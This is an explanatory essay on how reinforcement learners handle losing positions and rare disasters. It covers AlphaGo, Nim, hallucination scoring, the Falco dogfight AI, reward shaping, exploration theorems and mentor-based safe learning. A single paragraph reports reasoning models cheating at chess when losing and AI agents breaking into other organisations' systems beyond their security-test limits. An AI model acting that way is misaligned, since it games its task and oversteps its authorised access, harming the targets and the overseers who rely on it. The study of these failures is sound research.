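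An earlier version of AlphaGo once made a losing position worse before it resigned. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won the first three. In the fourth, Lee played a surprising wedge in the centre at move 78, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but that its estimate of its chance of winning did not drop until about move 87. It then played a series of weak moves that lost it more points, and it resigned after move 180.

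The delay happened because AlphaGo failed to recognise that its position was bad. A common explanation for the weak moves is that AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning and ignored the margin, which did not affect its reward. Suppose a solid move would keep the score close but win only 2 per cent of the time, while a crude threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it would win 3 per cent of the time. The program would choose the threat, even if a correct answer left it much further behind. A human who wanted to stay close and wait for a mistake would choose the solid move.

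### Lost positions in Nim

To give up at the right time, a learner has to recognise that it is losing. Go programs do this very well, but they can fail at a much simpler game, Nim. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

In Nim, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the pile sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column. Equivalently, the exclusive-or of the pile sizes, called the nim-sum, is zero.

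| Piles | In binary | Columns with an odd number of 1s | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 001, 010, 011 | none | loses |
| 1, 3, 5 | 001, 011, 101 | all three | wins |

The test works because every move changes a single pile, so a move from a sum of zero always makes the sum nonzero. From any nonzero sum, some move restores zero. With piles of 1, 3 and 5, the winning move is to take three counters from the largest pile, which leaves 1, 3 and 2. The player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

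In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether a program modelled on AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, could learn this from self-play. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026). The five-pile game started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-pile game added a pile of 11, and the seven-pile game added piles of 11 and 13.

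The right answer is known for every position, so Zhou and Riis could check directly how often the network's preferred move was a winning one and how often its value estimate had the right sign.

| | 5 piles | 6 piles | 7 piles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Preferred move, compared with random choice | much better | smaller advantage | about the same |
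| Correct value estimates | about 90% | above 60% | about 50% |

The five-pile figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. A network that called every position won would also be right 90 per cent of the time. On the seven-pile board, about 6 per cent of positions are lost. If the 10,000 positions in the researchers' test were a plain random sample, always answering "won" would have scored about 94 per cent, far more than the network did. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many lost positions the network recognised. Separate accuracy figures for lost and won positions would be better.

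At the start of the five-pile game, the network gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, removing the whole pile of nine. But with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight from the last pile, when the only winning move is to take seven. The value network correctly rated taking eight as losing, but more search didn't help because it hardly tried taking seven. The reported shares work out at one visit to that move in the first 65,536 simulations, and about nine in more than 4 million.

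On a six-pile position, the network favored wrong moves less strongly, and the search found the winning move after 65,536 simulations. At the start of the seven-pile game, the network rated nearly every move alike and gave every resulting position a value near zero. The search did not identify any of the three winning moves, even after four million simulations. The value estimate here would never fall low enough to trigger a resignation rule like AlphaGo Zero's.

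### Why the network struggles

A chess or Go player can usually tell something about who is ahead from part of the board, but a Nim player who can't see one large pile may have almost no idea who is winning. Removing a single counter can turn a lost position into a won one. The network has to learn parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is often hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

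Self-play makes this worse. After each game, the algorithm labels all the winner's positions as won and all the loser's as lost. Early in training, both sides play badly, so a player often loses from a winning position, and the network learns the wrong label. In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), Zhou and Riis found that even a modest rate of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing. Poor estimates then lead to poor play, which produces more wrong labels.

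Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments on the five-pile board to test whether parity was the problem. First, they replaced the neural network with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. The table of moves reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly double the network's. In the second, each player could take counters only from its own piles. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

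These results are good evidence that parity hampers the choice of moves. They are weaker evidence that it hampers the recognition of lost positions, since the table's value estimates were no better than the network's. Both experiments also used the small board, where the value network hadn't collapsed. Too little training could partly explain the seven-pile failure. If each of about 500 rounds used 100 games, as the description suggests, the program played about 50,000 games, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first training run. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that such programs can never master Nim.

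They also built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and showed it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and had far more training. Its network gave a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. The search corrected the error almost immediately, so the example supports their account of the network but does not show that the whole program fails.

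Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly from every position. Expertise matters more for learning when to give up, because a champion can steer the game towards positions it has seen often and may have little experience of those in which it ought to stop. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) make the related point that AlphaZero can play strongly without playing perfectly, and they test this on games with known solutions, including Connect Four.

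Riis (2024) offers a partial remedy in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*. He proves that a restricted type of shallow network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if it is given only the current position. The task is much easier if the network is also given the previous position, provided that position was lost for the opponent. Suppose a player leaves piles of 1, 2 and 3, and the opponent takes one counter from the pile of three. The player can compare the two positions and undo the effect of the change by taking the pile of one, which leaves two equal piles.

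After training on a million examples from a 20-pile game, a network that saw two positions learned to make moves that keep a winning position, while one that saw a single position did poorly. But a player can't use this method to judge whether an unfamiliar position is lost. In another experiment, Riis had a network with several sets of move probabilities play a position out in different ways, and the pattern of results identified every won and lost position correctly. He trained these networks on correct answers, however, and does not claim that self-play would discover the same solutions.

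Language models can play Nim well without any of these methods. Rada and Lisý started games with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the same position that the correct opening move leaves in the five-pile game. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played perfectly, and even GPT-5 nano chose a best move 95.5 per cent of the time. These results are consistent with Zhou and Riis's, because the board is small and language models may have read the solution to Nim, which no self-play learner starts with. The scores also exclude positions where all moves are equally good. These include every lost position, since every move from one loses, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can recognise a lost position.

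## What happens when the reward misprices losing and fighting

A learner that can detect that it is beaten still needs an incentive to stop fighting. A language model that lacks the answer to a question faces a similar choice: it can say so, which amounts to giving up, or it can guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making confident false statements partly because the usual tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

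Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this binary grading, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns 0. On any question, a model's best guess scores more on average than abstaining, as long as it has some chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining.

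### A penalty for wrong answers

They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 by answering. One that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2, so it should abstain. This is the quitting rule for a contest that a player can leave for free. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. A later paper on the same proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives 3.)

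The size of the penalty can decide which of two models looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the average scores are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
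| Average score with no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score with a penalty of 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score with a penalty of 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher despite giving almost three times as many of them. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that developers in effect optimise for test scores when they choose data and designs, even though these scores are not training rewards. It also shows how accuracy scores can discourage a developer from making a model more careful. The experimenters had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this lowered the average score from 0.49 to 0.42 when wrong answers had no penalty, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 when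 the penalty was 1.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) puts the penalty into the training reward itself. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, where the developer sets λ to suit the task. The paper's suggested values are 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above 50 per cent for homework and about 99 per cent for diagnosis. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary method, which produces a model that always answers.

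Even with the right penalty, a model can answer too often if it overestimates its chance of being right. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 3, answering would gain 0.2 on average if its confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 0.6. In another part of the SimpleQA experiment, the questions stated the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the penalty rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The experimenters told the models about the penalty but did not train them on it, so the result doesn't show how much such training would help.

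If an honest loss and being caught cheating score the same, a losing player can't lower its score by cheating. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cheated when they were losing at chess. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that some of their AI agents had gone beyond the limits of security tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The training reward may have contributed to both the cheating and the break-ins, but this has not been proven.

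### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Falco, a program built by Heron Systems to fly simulated fighter aircraft, is an early example of a very aggressive learner. In August 2020 it won the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, held by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Eight teams had built programs to fight each other at close range. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Falco had learned by reinforcement from at least 4 billion training examples.

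In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), whose laboratory ran the contest for DARPA, attribute Falco's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. In the last event, Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none. Most of its kills came early, at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. Banger survived the first passes only in the fifth fight, by turning hard out of the plane of the fight.

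Human pilots avoid close head-on attacks in training. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes simulated attacks that came within 100 feet of a collision, although training rules set a limit of 500 feet. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, pilots compare the tactic to a game of chicken and point out that it would break training regulations, which do not apply in real combat. The rule makes sense for two pilots on an exercise, who gain little from a kill and could both die in a collision, whereas a collision in the simulator killed nobody.

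Falco's reward may have penalized dying too lightly. This is a guess, because DeMay and colleagues do not give the reward function, but Falco's record indicates how large the penalty would have had to be to discourage it from fighting. Against the other programs, it scored 213 kills and died 16 times. If a kill earned 1 point and a death subtracted 1, Falco averaged about 0.86 points per fight. The average would fall to zero only if a death subtracted about 13.3 points, the ratio of 213 to 16. So if Falco could have stayed out of these fights for a reward of 0, it would have had a reason to do so only if a death subtracted more than that. A human pilot would presumably weigh death far more heavily.

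(The record covers all of Falco's fights against other programs, including those it won in other ways, so the figure for head-on attacks alone could be different.)

Falco's aggression could also have come from its high chance of winning. The simulator gave each program perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic, and Falco aimed better than a person can. If worse information cut its share of wins to 70 per cent, the penalty for death at which fighting stops being worthwhile would fall from 13.3 times the reward for a kill to 2.3 times. A designer who saw only the head-on attacks could not tell whether the reward penalised death too little or the simulator made winning too easy.

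### Air combat in real aircraft

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI pilots into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with two human pilots on board. The AI still learned by trial and error in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it taught itself through "billions" of simulations covering a wide range of conditions and rules of engagement.

The developers also restricted what the system could do in the air. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that they added rules shortly before the live flights, including the aircraft's structural limits. Officials let a program fly the X-62A only after it had shown it could routinely fly the aircraft safely. The team made 21 test flights before the first dogfights with a crewed F-16 in 2023. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the dogfights began with defensive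 manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, four times the distance in the training rule.

DARPA says the system broke no training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the pilots on board never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Both claims come from organisations involved in the programme, and DARPA has kept the results of the fights classified.

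The clean record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that reward alone can teach a program to keep a fighter aircraft at a safe distance. The program could follow a distance rule because breaking it lowers the reward, because other software blocks the manoeuvre, or because engineers rejected every version that broke the rule in simulation. All three would produce the same flights, but the reward would have taught the restraint only in the first case.

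### Too much caution in a wargame

A designer worried about aggression might add a penalty for losing or for acting. Wang and Soatto tried this in a small wargame for *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course project, and got programs that did too little.

The game is a simplified version of Hedgemony, which the RAND Corporation created to help US defence planners think about how to spend limited resources. Two players with different goals manage their forces over 20 turns. They move at the same time, and neither sees the whole situation. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against an opponent that followed fixed rules, then played against saved versions of the other side.

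Wang and Soatto kept the game the same and changed the reward. One group of programs trained on the game's own scoring. A second group received an extra penalty for bad outcomes, which Wang and Soatto call loss aversion, and a third received a penalty for unnecessary or expensive actions.

Training was stable with the game's own scoring, and later versions consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations. Adding either penalty often made play passive, and many games ran out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to protect the score they had and avoid any engagement that could lower it.

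Wang and Soatto think that the extra penalties counted the same risks twice, because Hedgemony already rewards players for saving resources and preparing for surprises. The same double counting can happen in the land game, where a player loses 10 points in a fight and earns 1 for an unopposed seizure. If the rival fights 5 per cent of the time, seizing the land is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. Suppose the designer doubles the loss from a fight to 20, although the original 10 already covered all the damage. Seizing is now worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the player leaves the land alone. If the designer also doubles the rival's loss, the rival has even less reason to resist.

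The experiment is too limited to show how large this effect is. It is a small student project without peer review, and its programs do not play at a human level. Wang and Soatto planned to compare the playing styles that different rewards produce, but only if later versions in each group reliably beat earlier ones. The groups with extra penalties never met that condition. Their programs may have been passive because passivity was the best response to the new rewards, or because training broke down before they learned to play well. Wang and Soatto report that the penalties also suppressed exploration, which makes a breakdown more plausible.

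Whether passive play counts as a failure also depends on what the game is for. Wang and Soatto judge their programs as players of Hedgemony, where a game that ends undecided is a poor result. In a real crisis, the designer might want both sides to avoid a damaging fight until time runs out. If the game's score leaves out some of the damage from fighting, an extra penalty accounts for what is missing rather than counting the same damage twice.

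### Which added rewards are harmless

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning. A program learns slowly when its only reward comes at the end of a long game, so they give it smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. In one early experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

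Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from position s to position s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. A program that rides in a circle gains potential on one half of the lap and loses it on the other, so with γ = 1 the lap earns nothing extra.

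The potentials in the middle of a game always cancel in this way. If finished games have a potential of zero, the discounted extra rewards from a whole game add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting position. The learner cannot change that total by playing differently, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

For the same reason, this kind of shaping cannot correct a reward that penalizes war too little. Suppose peace has a potential of 5, war has a potential of 0, and γ is 1. The shaping subtracts 5 points when a player starts a war, but a player that stays at peace also loses 5 points when the game ends, because the potential then drops to 0. If war was worth 2 points more than peace before the shaping, it is still worth 2 points more afterwards.

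Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but multiplying only the losses can change it. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result by showing that some kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from one position to another don't rule out such a change. The loss aversion and action costs in MiniHedgemony are not potential-based, so Wang and Soatto expected them to affect how the programs played.

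A designer who wants a learner to fight less than its current reward encourages has to add a penalty that lacks this guarantee, and get its size right. Attacking is still worthwhile if the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large may also stop the learner from defending itself.

Potential-based shaping can still change what a program does while it is learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that adding such shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the program's initial value estimates. A low potential for war therefore works like an initial guess that war is bad. The program may try war less often at first, but if war earns more reward, enough experience of it will correct the guess.

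The original guarantee covers a single learner, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note. When several players learn at once, there may be more than one equilibrium. Wang and Soatto cite work by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showing that potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium the players reach without changing the equilibria themselves. In the land game, a designer who added potential-based rewards only to speed up training could move two learners from the equilibrium with restraint to the one without it.

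## Losses too rare or too final to learn from experience

A learner may fail to learn to avoid a disaster even if the reward penalizes it correctly. Suppose that attacking earns 1 point in almost every game, but once in 10,000 games it ends in a disaster that scores −20,000. Holding back always scores 0. On average an attack is worth 0.9999 − 2, or about −1, so the best policy is never to attack.

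The price has no effect on the learner until the disaster happens. If it attacks in every game, its chance of meeting the disaster at least once in N games is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

This comes to about 10 per cent for 1,000 games, 63 per cent for 10,000 and 95 per cent for 30,000. Until the first disaster, every game rewards aggression. A cleverer learning algorithm doesn't help, because the results so far are the same as if attacking were harmless. (The same arithmetic limits what a run of clean tests can prove about a finished system.)

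Whether a disaster is too rare to learn from depends on how many games the program plays. AlphaGo Zero's first training run had 4.9 million games, which would include about 490 disasters if one happened every 10,000 games on average. If the disaster happened once in 100 million games, the run would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one.

### Rare losses and hot stoves

People also tend to neglect rare losses when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. In one, a student could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points). Some students read the odds. Others pressed two buttons to draw sample results, for as long as they liked, and then made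 one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who sampled.

Most of the samplers stopped too early to judge the risk. The median number of draws was 15, or about seven from each button, and a loss with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, while six of the other 13 did. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, and the first half predicted 59 per cent.

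Psychologists disagree about how much sampling error explains people's tendency to underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006) suggested that sampling error accounts for the effect, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond that. For a machine, small samples are enough to cause the problem. People can read warnings, but a program trained on reward alone has only its own experience to learn from. Hertwig and colleagues make the same point about animals.

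Many programs also give more weight to recent results. With the update rule from Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player and α at 0.1, one disaster lowers the estimate for attacking from 1 to about −2,000. Each later success moves the estimate a tenth of the way back to 1, so after 73 successes it is positive again and the program goes back to attacking. If the program explores by attacking in one game out of 100, its restraint lasts about 7,300 games. The next disaster is, on average, 10,000 attacks away.

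Other learners never return to an option that has hurt them. Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will afterwards avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones. Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that this hot stove effect follows from repeating whatever has worked. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that a learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option stops choosing it and gets no evidence to correct the estimate. Denrell and March find that slower or less reliable learning weakens the bias, but also makes the learner stick longer with options that really are bad.

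The two effects oppose each other when the worst result is also the rarest. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between a certain 3 points and a gamble that gave 4 points 80 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. Neglect of the rare zero favours the gamble, while the hot stove effect favours the certain 3. The students gambled 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in an earlier experiment, and Fujikawa concludes that the effects seemed to cancel out. Individual students differed widely, though, with one gambling every time and three gambling exactly once.

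The attacker in the invented example could make either mistake. Suppose it keeps an average of all its results from attacking and stops for good once the average falls below 0. Over 1,000 games, it has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting the disaster and holding back from then on, and a 90 per cent chance of attacking throughout. Whether it learns restraint depends on luck, and hardly at all on whether restraint is right. If the disaster scored −5,000, attacking would be worth about +0.5 on average and the learner ought to attack, but its chance of stopping would be the same.

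### Losses that end the learning

So far we have assumed that the learner survives its disasters, but it can't learn from one that destroys it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this is a problem for any agent that explores enough to be sure of learning the best policy in every environment.

They study asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment with computable probabilities, such an agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best available from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

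The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets opportunities to cause its own destruction.

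The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose an agent keeps passing a red button but only ever presses it five times. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press, then gives maximum reward forever. Since the agent never presses a sixth time, it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up maximum reward for noticeably less, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies to any finite number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent must press the button infinitely often.

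If each press has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 0.01, that limit is below 1 per cent after 500 presses.

(One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and so could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.)

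The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI, the idealised reward learner from Hutter's earlier work, starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates these probabilities from experience. It may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a one-in-four chance to the second action giving 1 immediately, so the action is worth trying. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it will ever give 1 at about 1 in 103 and does better never to try it again.

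This restraint is sensible, but it comes largely from the agent's starting beliefs. An agent with different starting beliefs could receive the same rewards and keep exploring.

Engineers don't require their programs to succeed in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't show that every learner is doomed. But many ordinary learners keep choosing random actions at a fixed rate, and a program that does this will eventually choose a fatal one if it keeps getting the chance.

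### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. Mentee is idealised, because it has to track a probability for every computable environment.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces those probabilities with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities, so even a small average risk can be fatal over many rounds. An agent that is 99.9 per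 cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

The goal is for the agent to survive almost as often as the mentor, with a total gap that shrinks towards zero over longer runs, while asking for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. In one example, a line of situations is divided into many short sections, and a separate coin toss determines the safe action in each, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections, and in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

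Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations, a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then taking m(x′) instead of m(x) in situation x can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′.

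Their algorithm combines two methods:

1. It gives a weight to each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor, when asked, took that same action. If even that one is too different, it asks for help. Otherwise it acts.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

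An agent could meet this standard by staying safe and achieving nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore extend the guarantee to reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent fails if it makes a ruinous mistake early, even if it then does as well as it still can. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. They believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in such an environment when it is unknown to the agent.

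The rate of requests for help can fall extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on requests over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this allows requests in about 3 per cent of a million steps for n = 1 and about 53 per cent for n = 10. For n = 10, the rate drops to 1 per cent only after 10^44 steps. The limit covers the worst case, and Plaut and colleagues expect some initial data to improve it a lot, but they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

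The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, so if the mentor would start a war in some crisis, an agent that matches the mentor may start it too. The method also falls outside training on reward alone, because the agent learns from demonstrations and, in both papers, never observes a reward. The proofs show that an agent can learn a mentor's caution without first suffering the disaster.

A learner without a mentor might still learn from smaller accidents. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who survives serious food poisoning and is more careful with food afterwards. Their model doesn't cover this kind of learning, and they leave it for future work. Such learning would depend on the smaller accidents having the same causes as the fatal ones.

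### Losing in simulation

One reply is to let the system experience disasters in a simulator. Falco's simulated aircraft was destroyed 16 times against the other programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials, without anyone being hurt. The system can also keep learning after a simulated loss because the next game starts afresh, which removes the exploration theorem's threat of destruction.

Simulation can also make a rare disaster common. In the invented example, a designer could make the disaster happen in one attack out of 100, so that the learner almost always encounters it within its first 1,000 games. The designer would then have to change the disaster's score from −20,000 to −200 to keep the average value of an attack at about −1.

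That adjustment depends on knowing the true rate. Suppose the designer believes it is one in 10,000 when it is really one in 100,000. An attack is then worth about +0.8, so the simulator has taught the program to hold back when it should attack. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an attack is worth about −19, and a program trained to value it at −1 will be far too willing to attack when the prize is larger. There is no record from which to estimate the rate for nuclear war, and someone also has to decide how many points to subtract for a destroyed city.

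The designer must also anticipate the disaster. If a simulator leaves out one of the ways a border clash can grow into a war, attacks that would start a war that way look safe. Training then makes the problem worse, because a program that searches for high reward will tend to find those attacks and choose them.

Plaut and colleagues have a related objection to training only in the laboratory. A sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it is in use, and machine learning models often behave unpredictably in those. A simulator can still teach a program to avoid the disasters its designers understand, and asking for help is meant to prevent the others.

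### Clipped rewards

Even when a disaster occurs at the right rate in training and is scored correctly, the training method can shrink the penalty before the learner receives it. DeepMind's early programs for Atari video games turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. Scores vary greatly between these games, and clipping them let the same training settings work for all of them. It also left the programs unable to tell a large loss from a small one.

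In the invented example, clipping turns the disaster's −20,000 into −1. An attack is then worth 0.9999 − 0.0001, or 0.9998, on average, so a learner that meets the disaster hundreds of times will still attack. Clipping raises the chance of disaster above which attacking stops being worthwhile from 1 in 20,001 to 1 in 2.

Some programs leave the reward unchanged but limit how far any single result can move a value estimate. This keeps training stable, but it can cause the same problem. If α is small and every result is treated as at most 1 point away from the current estimate, the estimate for attacking settles at about 0.9999, no matter how terrible the disaster is.

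Unlike clipping, dividing every reward by 20,000 would preserve the best policy. The disaster would then score −1, but an ordinary win only 0.00005, and a neural network might have trouble learning from differences that small.

Clipping can also remove restraint when the danger is neither rare nor final. In the land game, it turns the −10 for a fight into −1 and leaves the +1 for an unopposed seizure unchanged. Against a rival who fights 40 per cent of the time, seizing the land is worth −3.4 on average, but clipping raises that to +0.2, so the player attacks a rival who should have deterred it.

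## Holding back against a rival who can retaliate

In the land game, the player leaves the land alone if it expects the rival to fight. But the rival loses 10 points by fighting and only 1 by giving up the land, so if the two sides meet only once, the rival has no reason to carry out a threat to fight. If they will meet again, fighting can be worthwhile because it may change what the player does next time.

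Game theorists usually use the prisoner's dilemma to study repeated interactions. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, which is the restrained choice, or defect. Each cell gives the player's reward first and the rival's second.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the player does better by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. The same is true for the rival, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

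### When retaliation can keep the peace

Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and the rival cooperates until the player defects once, then defects forever. The standard names for the four rewards are T (5) for defecting against a cooperator, R (3) for mutual cooperation, P (1) for mutual defection and S (0) for cooperating with a defector. The discount rate, γ, is here the weight on the next round's reward. If the game might end after any round, γ also includes the chance of another round.

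A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these rewards, the threshold for γ is 2/4, or 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat of permanent retaliation isn't enough to deter defection.

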